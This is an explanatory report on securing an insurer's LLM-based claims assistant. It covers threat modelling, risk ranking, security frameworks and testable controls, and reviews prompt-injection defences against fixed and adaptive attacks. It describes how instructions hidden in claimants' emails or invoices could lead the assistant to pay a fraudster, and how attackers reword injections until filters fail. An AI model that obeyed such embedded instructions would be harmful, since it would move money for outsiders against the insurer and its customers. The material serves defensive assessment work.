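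A more basic challenge to both tests is that models may now resist injection well enough to make them unnecessary, but it is safer to apply them and treat a resistant model as an extra protection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios against recent Claude models with automatic approval, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The result is impressive, but it concerns coding agents. Even if the attempts were independent, no successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, which could be enough for an attacker who can send the insurer unlimited emails.

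### Ranking and assigning the risks

A common way to rank risks is to multiply the likely frequency of each by the loss it would cause. For the frequency of injections, the insurer could start from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analysed a public competition where two common strategies each succeeded in 3.4 per cent of attempts. At that rate, if 300 emails a year contained an attempt to trigger a payment, about ten would succeed. The other figures in the table are guesses for illustration, with losses in euros.

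| Risk | First guess (times a year × loss) | Yearly loss | Second guess | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply discloses other customers' records | 0.1 × 400,000 | 40,000 | 0.025 × 400,000 | 10,000 |
| A handler sends a wrong refusal | 600 × 50 | 30,000 | 600 × 50 | 30,000 |
| Attachments run up the model bill | 4 × 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 × 2,000 | 8,000 |
| An injection pays a fraudster | 10 × 500 | 5,000 | 200 × 500 | 100,000 |

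Under the second guess, fraudulent payments go from last place to first. That guess is plausible because the first treats every attempt as independent, whereas a fraudster who finds wording that works will send it again, perhaps 200 times before anyone checks. Disclosure drops from first place to third only because the insurer now expects it every forty years instead of every ten, and the insurer has no data to show which frequency is right.

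Microsoft rejects this multiplication for systems at massive scale, because a low probability makes a severe risk look acceptable. It would rank risks by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review for rare, severe ones. The argument about scale is weaker for the insurer, which would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every two years. But the guesses are unreliable, and that is reason enough to follow the advice. The insurer should deal first with disclosure and repeated payments, which could each cost hundreds of thousands of euros. It shouldn't neglect the wrong refusals, which cost little each but affect 600 customers a year.

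Each risk then needs an owner with the authority to act on it. The head of payments could be responsible for fraudulent payments, the data custodian for data disclosure, the claims manager for wrongly refused claims, and the engineering lead for running costs. OpenAI adds that a threat model should record what would trigger a new review.

### How a poor threat model shows itself

One sign of an incomplete threat model is that it lists only malicious users as attackers. AWS's example of a customer-service chatbot can lead readers to make this mistake. The chatbot passes the customer's identity to the order system, so a customer who pretends to be someone else still gets only their own orders. This works when the attacker is the user, but in the insurer's case the attacker is the person who wrote the email, who is not the user.

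Another sign is a diagram that shows the user's message going into the model and an answer coming out, with no tool results or memory. An assessor can check for this by taking the full context of one real request and looking for each piece of text in the table of entry points. Any piece without a row is a gap. Microsoft also says that a threat model has to describe the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents.

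A threat model can also become outdated after launch. AWS notes that model updates, edited prompts and new tools can each introduce new ways to fail. The assessor can compare the dates of those changes with the date the threat model was last revised. If the insurer last revised its threat model in January and gave the assistant a tool for issuing refunds in March, nobody has assessed how a hidden instruction could make the assistant misuse that tool.

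## Choosing control frameworks and turning them into checks

Once each risk has an owner, the insurer has to decide what the owners should do and how an outsider could verify that they did it. Many published frameworks can help, but they serve different purposes. For example, a supplier asked how it protects its assistant from hidden instructions might reply that it has an ISO certificate. That certificate covers how the company manages AI, and the auditor may never have tested the assistant by attacking it.

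Most of the documents that people call frameworks belong to one of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the insurer does with it | What an outsider can learn from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | OWASP Top 10 | Looks for gaps in its threat model | Which dangers the insurer considered |
| Control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53, AI Controls Matrix | Picks measures that fit its risks | Which measures it chose and, after a test, whether they work |
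| Certifiable management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets up a process for making and reviewing decisions about AI | Whether an auditor found that process in place |
| Law | EU AI Act | Works out whether the law covers the application, then complies | Whether it meets a legal duty |

Risk lists and NIST's taxonomy of attacks contain no requirements, so nobody can comply with them. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them.

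### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's baseline standard is probably the easiest major framework to apply to a single application. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is meant for anyone who develops or operates an AI system, except academics whose systems are only for research. Following it is voluntary, though a business partner could require it in a contract.

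The standard has 13 principles: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Each contains numbered provisions, most of which name the party that has to act. For example, system operators have to log system and user actions, while developers have to publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the components are genuine. A company that only operates a bought application can skip many of the provisions, but the insurer can skip very few because it develops the assistant, operates it and controls its data.

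An assessor has to distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. The insurer must log what the assistant does and test it before deployment. Analysing the logs, hiring independent testers and building in the means for human oversight are only recommended. An insurer could therefore meet every requirement even if its own developers ran all the tests and nobody read the logs. For an application that moves money, it would be sensible to treat these recommendations as requirements.

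Following the standard produces much of the evidence an assessor needs, including a written assessment of the business need and security risks, an inventory of assets, an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and plans for incidents and recovery. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to evaluate a system against the provisions.

The standard has gaps that matter for the claims assistant. ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction but not in any provision. An assessor has to treat it as covered by the requirement that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", which sets no threshold for passing. The standard also does little for claimants, because the duties to explain how an application uses people's data concern its end-users, who at the insurer are the claims handlers. Data protection law would still require the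 insurer to inform claimants, but an assessor who checked only against ETSI's provisions would not notice if the insurer had failed to do so.

Only two provisions concern end of life. One applies when an organisation transfers a model or training data to someone else, and the other when it decommissions a model or system. In both cases, the organisation must involve the data custodians and dispose of the material securely. Neither provision covers cancelling the application's passwords and access keys, so the insurer should add that to its own list.

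### NIST's framework, profiles and overlays

A team that says "We follow NIST" could mean any of several documents, which range from very general to very specific. The most general is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of 2023, which groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers all the harm AI might do, including unfair treatment and effects on society, and is popular with risk and compliance departments. The framework is voluntary, as is a 2024 profile that applies it to generative AI and covers risks such as invented facts.

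A company that works through the AI RMF will have a register of risks, a list of who is responsible for them and some measurements, but not much on security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI RMF refers readers to NIST's other frameworks for security guidance.

The Cyber AI Profile is meant to provide the link. NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many security departments already use, lists outcomes for organisations to achieve, such as regularly reviewing access permissions. It groups them into six functions, from governing security to recovering from an attack. The profile prioritises these outcomes for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these purposes is closely relevant to the claims assistant.

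A security manager could use the profile to compare the outcomes the insurer has achieved with those it wants. But the outcomes don't specify how to achieve them, so the comparison can't show whether a particular control works. The profile is also unfinished. At a workshop in January 2026, participants told NIST that they needed consistent terms, and discussed how stable the profile would remain over time. After three more working sessions in the spring, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

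NIST's control overlays will be the most specific documents. Each overlay selects controls for a particular situation from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adds guidance and recommended settings. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many companies borrow from it. NIST has proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

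NIST has not published its overlay for generative AI. In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed it as a proposed use case and offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first two volumes as drafts by the end of June and complete the series in 2027. NIST changed the project's short name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, after a presidential order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Older documents still use COSAiS.

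The outline is still useful as a preview. Its entry for AC-06, least privilege (giving each component only the access its task needs), has fields for the phases in which the control applies, NIST's assumptions, advice on adapting it and the attack it addresses. One of the outline's two examples is software that screens CVs from the public, so it is exposed to strangers' files just as the claims assistant is. Until the generative volume arrives, the insurer could borrow controls from this outline, such as those for checking inputs and preventing data from leaving.

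NIST assumes that an organisation using its overlays already has the moderate baseline, a standard selection of SP 800-53 controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. A company that adopted only the overlay would lack the ordinary security controls in that baseline. The planned life cycle also leaves out retirement, covering only training, deployment and maintenance. Companies outside government can choose which of NIST's controls to adopt, so an assessor should ask for the list of controls a company selected and its reasons for leaving out the others.

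### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the framework to choose when customers want a certificate. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as following a management cycle. The organisation's leaders have to take responsibility, assess risks and impacts, keep records, carry out audits and correct what the audits find. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and human oversight. An organisation may leave some of these out if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

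An assessor can therefore ask for the certificate, the statement of applicability, the internal audit reports and a record of what the organisation corrected. The assessor should read the certificate's scope first, because a certificate that covers only the department that builds pricing models has no bearing on the claims assistant. Even if the assistant is in scope, the auditor mainly checks whether the insurer has a sound process for deciding what the payment tool may do, so a poor decision can pass if the right people made and recorded it. The standard also has few technical security measures, so organisations often combine it with ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent for information security.

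The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has the technical detail that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The first version, from July 2025, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains, such as identity and access management, data security and supply chain. Cloud companies use it to describe their security to customers, and buyers use it to question suppliers. It assigns controls to parties in the supply chain, including the model provider, the application developer and the customer. This would help the insurer work out which controls it can leave to its model provider.

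The matrix comes with a questionnaire for suppliers. Completed questionnaires are quick to obtain and easy to compare, but the answers are self-reported. The insurer should ask for proof of the few answers it depends on most, such as how long the provider keeps the text of claimants' emails.

### Shorter frameworks

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes a table that is useful for finding gaps in a plan. It maps 15 families of controls to four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven families, including access control, logging and supply chain security, appear in every phase. RAND repeats them because the same safeguard takes a different form as a system develops. Decommissioning appears under design as well as operation, so a team using the table will think about retirement before building anything.

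RAND also ranks the controls within each phase by how much risk they could reduce, using a weighted sum of threats listed by OWASP and BIML, a research institute for machine learning security. The ranking is calculated from lists of threats, so it doesn't measure how well the controls work in practice. RAND offers it only as a starting point.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) maps 15 risks to the parts of an AI system and separates the duties of model creators from those of model users. According to Batzolis and colleagues, version 2.0 added concerns about agents, but the framework has no stage for decommissioning and doesn't refer to outside rules such as the AI Act. The insurer could use it to prepare questions for its model provider.

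OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is closer to a test plan, because each requirement is written so that a tester can check it. OWASP also has an Agent Control Standard and a maturity framework for agentic systems. The maturity framework grades how well established an organisation's practices are, so it is more useful for planning next year's security work than for deciding whether an assistant is ready to go live.

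### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

The security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act apply only to systems that the law classifies as high-risk, and the claims assistant is probably not one of them. Annex I concerns AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, which does not include windscreen claims. If the insurer later adapted the assistant to help price health insurance, it would have built a high-risk system and would have to meet Article 15.

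The duty also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the Act, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private company could launch a high-risk system in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 until it changed the design significantly. That may happen soon for an application built on a rented model, because the provider will eventually replace the model and the company may have to redesign the application around the new one.

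The duty is broad. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not on this list, although it fits the general description well. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) criticises the requirements as so vague that it is hard to tell engineers what would satisfy them.

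Harmonised standards are supposed to solve this problem. If a system conforms to one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has appeared, on quality management. The cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft and went out for comment in May. ETSI's standard cannot take its place because it does not carry the same presumption.

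The draft's table of contents, published in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely. About eleven pages cover measures against the five kinds of threat that the article lists. The clause on threats to generative models takes up no more than one page, so builders of LLM applications may get little detail from the standard even when it is final.

Other legal duties already apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55 of the AI Act since August 2025, and the insurer's model provider may be one of them. The insurer has to protect personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation and probably has to manage its IT risks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms. An assessor who stopped after finding that the system is not high-risk under the AI Act would miss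 both of the insurer's duties.

### Where the requirements fall in the life cycle

Batzolis and colleagues worked out where in an LLM's life each provision of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act applies. They divided that life into 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They started a new stage wherever it changed materially who could attack, what an attacker could reach or how they could get access. For example, they separated training on sample answers from training on human preferences because different people could corrupt the two, in different ways.

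They then classified the provisions by whether they shape a decision, such as which data to train on, or produce evidence, such as a log or report. They tied 33 provisions to particular layers. Eleven of these concerned data and models, and ten of those 11 shaped decisions. The 22 that applied later all produced evidence.

Batzolis and colleagues conclude that a company can satisfy every later requirement while its early decisions remain unverified. If someone poisoned the training data, the damage would already be in the model by the time a regulator saw the first report. They also point out that the company deploying a system becomes accountable for how it runs but usually can't see how others developed it. The insurer is in this position with its rented model. Even perfect logs of its own can't show what went into the training data, so it has to ask the provider.

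The counts depend heavily on judgement. Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might assign some provisions to neighbouring stages. They derived the stages from existing literature and have not yet validated them with data. The three incidents they discuss are only illustrations. They concede that the full model is complicated and suggest that organisations start with the four layers.

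Some of the classifications are debatable too. Batzolis and colleagues count human oversight among the provisions that produce evidence, but requiring a person to approve every payment also limits what an attacker can achieve. The table behind their counts omits Article 15, the AI Act's main security duty for high-risk systems. That article requires systems to withstand attacks, which is more than producing evidence, so including it might have made the result for the later layers less clear-cut.

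The pattern is also a better fit for companies that train models than for companies that rent them. The insurer's most important security decision was to give the assistant a payment tool, which it did in the application layer, the last of the four. A requirement that limits permissions is more useful to the insurer than another requirement to produce a report.

### Whether conformity reduces incidents

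None of these frameworks comes with data showing that organisations following it have fewer incidents. ETSI's standard consists of requirements, RAND's ranking is a calculation, and Batzolis and colleagues analysed texts. Some of the frameworks are also too new to have a track record.

It would be difficult to measure how well certification prevents incidents. Companies that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with other companies would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They may also keep better logs and so discover more of their own incidents, which would make it look less effective. A single control is easier to test because testers can attack the same application with and without it and compare how often the attacks succeed.

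For now, the more modest case for using a framework is that a team with a list is less likely to forget something, and an assessor can check the team's work without inventing criteria. The insurer can get both benefits without adopting every framework. It could use ETSI's standard as its main list, because it covers the whole life cycle and specifies who has to act. When a provision is too general, the insurer could take more precise wording from SP 800-53 or the AI Controls Matrix. It should check the AI Act again whenever the assistant's purpose changes, and it can leave ISO/IEC 42001 until a customer asks for a certificate.

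### From a risk to a check

The insurer's threat model includes the danger that the assistant has more access than it needs. OWASP calls this excessive agency (LLM03 in the 2026 edition). The closest match in ETSI's standard is provision 5.1.2-6, which requires developers and operators to grant an AI system permissions on other systems "only ... as required for functionality" and to assess the risk of those permissions.

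Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. A claims manager could argue that the assistant needs to edit customer records because claimants sometimes move house, and the sentence offers no way to settle the matter. A testable control has to name an account, list what it may do and describe a result that would count as failure. It also needs one owner. ETSI assigns the duty to developers and system operators, but the insurer is both, so it has to choose a person. The data custodian should decide who can read customer records and the head of payments should decide who can move money, which means that the insurer needs two controls (the details are illustrative):

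| | Look-up tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Excessive agency | Excessive agency |
| Requirement | ETSI 5.1.2-6 | ETSI 5.1.2-6 |
| Control | The tool's account can read policies and the record of the customer whose claim is open. It cannot add, change or delete anything. | The tool's account can start a payment of up to 500 euros to the bank account already on the customer's record. It cannot add or change a payee. |
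| Owner | Data custodian | Head of payments |
| Test | Using the tool's account, try to change a test customer's address, then try to open an unrelated customer's record | Using the tool's account, request 501 euros for a test customer, then 50 euros to a new bank account |
| Failure | Either attempt succeeds | Either attempt succeeds |
| Evidence | List of permissions exported from the database, dated test log, risk assessment | List of permissions exported from the payment system, dated test log, risk assessment |
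| Repeat | Every three months and after any change to the tool | Every three months and after any change to the tool |

The tester tries to change an address using the tool's account directly, without going through the model, because the permissions have to block the change even when the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Asking the assistant to make the change would be easier, but a refusal would show only how the model responded to one request.

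The assessor should watch someone export the list of permissions, because a design document shows only what the insurer intended and a screenshot from last year may be out of date. The assessor should then compare the list with the logs. Suppose the look-up account has 14 permissions and the assistant used three of them in the past 90 days. The data custodian then has to remove the other 11 or justify each one with a current need, such as a report that runs once a year, rather than a possible future one.

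The assessor should also look for other ways the application can reach the database. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them, and this inventory should include every account the application can use. Developers sometimes build a first version with an administrator's account and leave its password in the settings. The look-up tool's own account could then pass every test while the application still had full access to the database through the administrator's account.

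The risk assessment should predate the launch. If the insurer wrote it the week before the audit, nobody used it to decide what access to give the assistant. The same files would serve as evidence for AC-06 in SP 800-53 and for the access controls in the AI Controls Matrix, so the insurer doesn't need to retest the account for each framework.

These two controls limit functions and permissions but not autonomy, which OWASP also counts among the causes of excessive agency. A dishonest claimant whose own bank account is on record could hide an instruction in an invoice and receive 300 euros without breaching either control. Preventing that might require a person to approve the payment. A different provision, 5.1.4-3, requires an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk to build and verify technical measures that make the oversight work. The insurer therefore needs a third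 control, which it can test by starting a payment that no handler has approved and checking that the payment system refuses it.

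## Filters and model training against prompt injection

Filters and special training are meant to stop the claims assistant from following a hidden instruction, while narrow permissions limit the damage if it does. These defences are popular because a team can add most of them without redesigning the application. They stop many routine attacks, but attackers who adjust their wording to a particular defence can usually get past it.

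### How the defences work

The simplest defence is a better prompt. The insurer's developers could tell the model to ignore any instructions in emails, then repeat the task after the email so that the claimant's words don't come last (prompt sandwiching). They could also mark the untrusted text, for example with an unusual character between the words, and tell the model not to obey marked text (spotlighting). Both methods may make an injection less likely to work, but neither can rule it out.

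A filter is a separate program that checks text entering or leaving the model. An input filter would check a claimant's email before the model reads it, and an output filter would check the draft reply or payment request. Most filters are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known injections. When a filter flags a message, the application can block it. DataFilter, a research system, instead removes the suspicious passage and lets the rest through.

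Some filters test how a model behaves when it reads the text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless one, such as summarising the documents. If the agent still requests a 320-euro payment when its only task is to summarise an invoice, something in the invoice probably prompted the request.

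Training aims to make the model itself ignore injected instructions. StruQ separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers, which it strips from incoming data so that an outsider can't forge them. It then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign pairs two answers to the same input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first. The insurer rents its model, so it can't easily do this training itself and depends on the provider's.

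A firewall in front of the application combines several of these checks. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes one with five layers. These limit the number of requests, check users' permissions, check the format of messages and tool calls, classify the meaning of single messages, and look for attacks that build up over a conversation. The firewall can block a message, redact part of it, redirect the user to a safe answer or alert someone.

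The authors work for NeuralTrust, a security company. Their design would suit an organisation with many AI applications, because it could set its rules and keep its logs in one place. But the layer that judges the meaning of single messages relies on classifiers or known patterns, so it is likely to have the same weaknesses as other filters. A firewall between the claims handlers and the assistant would also not receive the claimants' emails, which arrive through the mailbox, so the insurer would have to route incoming mail and tool results through it as well.

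### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. An agent carries out everyday tasks with simulated tools for email, workplace chat, banking and travel. The tester hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the hidden instruction asked. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

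AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the injection to get past a specific defence. A dishonest claimant could do this by sending an email, waiting to see whether any money arrives, and rewording the next email if none does.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

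Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample resources because they wanted to test whether a defence could hold, not how much effort it took to break. In the main automated test, an LLM wrote injections and revised them in response to feedback, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. For some defences, they used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

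The table gives the automated results on AgentDojo. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where it used Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
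| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 73% | 5% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Data Sentinel on other benchmarks and bypassed them in every case they tried. PIGuard resisted attacks best on AgentDojo, but it blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without the filter.

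Testing a filter only against a fixed attack can mislead. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. A supplier could therefore have tested a useless filter on that model with the fixed attack and truthfully reported that no attack got through.

Human contestants did even better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

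These percentages count a scenario as a success for the attacker if any one of up to 800 attempts works, so they don't predict what would happen to a single email. A defence that eventually fails may still take the attacker a lot of effort to beat. In one contest scenario, 11.1 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it. MELON helped much less with some other models, and success rates were often higher with PromptGuard than without it, perhaps because different people took part in each challenge.

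Contestants could also see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, whereas a claimant sees only the reply and any payout, so the insurer should be harder to attack. But the automated search typically needed only 14 to 46 attempts to find a working injection against the defended Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, and anyone can send that many emails.

Adapting an attack to a particular defence may not require much expertise. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (2025), AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rates rose by as much as 50 to 60 per cent.

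### A weaker attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* leaves open how much an ordinary criminal could achieve with less information and fewer attempts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker more like the dishonest claimant, who doesn't know which defence the agent has and learns only whether an injection worked. An LLM uses the previous results to rewrite the injection, for just six rounds. Because the process is automatic, other teams can run it against their own defences.

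Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28 per cent of adaptive ones. DataFilter let through 12.6 per cent of fixed attacks and 33.4 per cent of adaptive ones, while Protect AI let through 7.2 and 15.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to attack, and only 4.6 per cent of adaptive attacks on it got past PIGuard. These rates are well below those of Nasr and colleagues, as expected from a weaker attacker, but still high for an application that can move money.

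*AutoDojo* also shows that a filter's success depends on how precisely the user specifies the task. Some test requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to a given one. Others leave the details to a document ("pay the bill in this file") or let the document determine the action itself ("do everything on my to-do list"). With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request was fully specified and 54.2 per cent when the document determined the action. When the document determines the action, an attacker can write the injection as ordinary content, so a filter that looks for commands has little to detect.

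When the claims assistant is asked to deal with an incoming claim, the assistant's actions depend largely on the email, so filters are likely to be least reliable where the insurer most needs them. In the same tests, three defences that restrict what the application lets an agent do, rather than trying to recognise injections, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every type of request. Ma and several co-authors developed one of the three.

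### The model developers' own figures

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored so high on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could show little further improvement. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks, and uses the results to make its other models more robust.

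The table converts all results to attack success rates. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for its successor come from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The Claude figures come from the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic's published report on that model's tests, as summarised by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

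| Model | Attack success rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect | OpenAI's own test environments; GPT-Red generated the direct attacks |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect | OpenAI's own tests |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario |

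The companies tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol with different attacks and tasks, so the results don't show that Fable 5 is seven times as resistant as GPT-6 Sol. An agent that edits code, for example, reads different material from one that answers emails. A model may also do better against an attacker that its developer used in training than against one it has not seen.

How a developer counts successful attacks can matter even more. If 0.41 per cent of individual attempts succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 56 per cent of scenarios. The model would be far safer if 0.41 per cent were instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. Before relying on such a figure, a buyer should find out which measure it uses and whether the developer switched on extra filters during the test.

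An outside benchmark that runs the same attacks against every model makes models easier to compare. Anthropic states that Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, achieved the best result so far on such a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But such a benchmark wouldn't reproduce the insurer's emails, tools and prompts. As TechRepublic noted, OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

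The models in the table are no longer the newest. An insurer considering Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should look for prompt injection test results on that exact model, and check again whenever the provider replaces it.

### Why extra layers may add little

If each defence misses some attacks, combining several seems natural. To take illustrative figures, suppose the insurer's input filter misses 10 per cent of injections, its model follows 20 per cent of them and its output filter misses 30 per cent. If the three fail independently, 6 in every 1,000 attacks get through (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006).

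The layers may fail together, though. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks get past all three for a shared reason, such as an unusual phrasing that none of the developers included in their training examples. If about 6 of the other 950 also get through, the total is about 56, or 5.6 per cent, more than nine times as many as before.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the general formula. If a share γ of attacks can defeat every layer for a common reason, and the layers otherwise miss shares ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ independently, the share that gets through is at most:

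γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

Adding layers shrinks only the second part. A fourth layer that missed 10 per cent of attacks would reduce the insurer's total from about 56 to 51 per 1,000, and adding more layers could not guarantee a total below 50. If the insurer knew nothing about how the failures were related, it could rely only on its best layer, which lets through 100 per 1,000.

Filters are likely to share weaknesses. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested were variants of the same small language model, each trained on a similar mixture of harmless text and known attacks. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by searching for wordings that defeat every layer. The insurer would therefore gain more from a control that fails for different reasons than from a fourth filter. For example, a payment system could refuse any account not already on the customer's record, a check that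 doesn't depend on the email's wording.

### False alarms

Filters also flag honest messages, and these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's 40,000 monthly messages contain an injection. A filter that detects 90 per cent of attacks would catch 18 of them. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the other 39,980 messages, it would raise about 400 false alarms. Only 18 of roughly 418 alarms, or about one in 23, would be real.

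Checking the alarms would take about 35 hours a month at five minutes each. Handlers who find nothing wrong 22 times out of 23 may also stop looking carefully. Blocking every flagged message would avoid this work, but would hold up about 400 honest claimants a month to stop 18 attacks.

Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 40 false alarms, and nearly one alarm in three would be real. But a filter usually achieves this by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, so it would probably miss more attacks. The insurer has to measure the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on its own mail, because repair invoices often contain phrases such as "please pay within 14 days" that a filter might mistake for an injection.

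### What filters are good for

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. Someone who copies a known injection from the internet and sends it to a hundred companies will probably fail against a decent filter. If the filter stops most of these attempts, the insurer's security staff have more time for the unusual ones.

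Filters can also give the insurer an early warning, because an attacker who needs dozens of attempts to find wording that works is likely to trigger several alarms first. After a first alarm, the insurer could switch off the payment tool for that message and pass the claim to a handler, which would delay an honest claimant only briefly. After several alarms from one sender, it could investigate. An attacker could get around this by using many email addresses or practising on a similar system elsewhere, but both take time and money.

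An assessor should ask the filter's supplier whether its success rate was measured against fixed or adaptive attacks, how many attempts the attacker had, and how many harmless messages the filter blocked. The assessor should then pick some of last month's alarms and ask the insurer what it did about each one. If nobody can answer, the filter isn't providing any warning. Even good answers wouldn't justify raising the payment limit or removing human approval, because they don't guarantee that the next injection will fail.

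## Application designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

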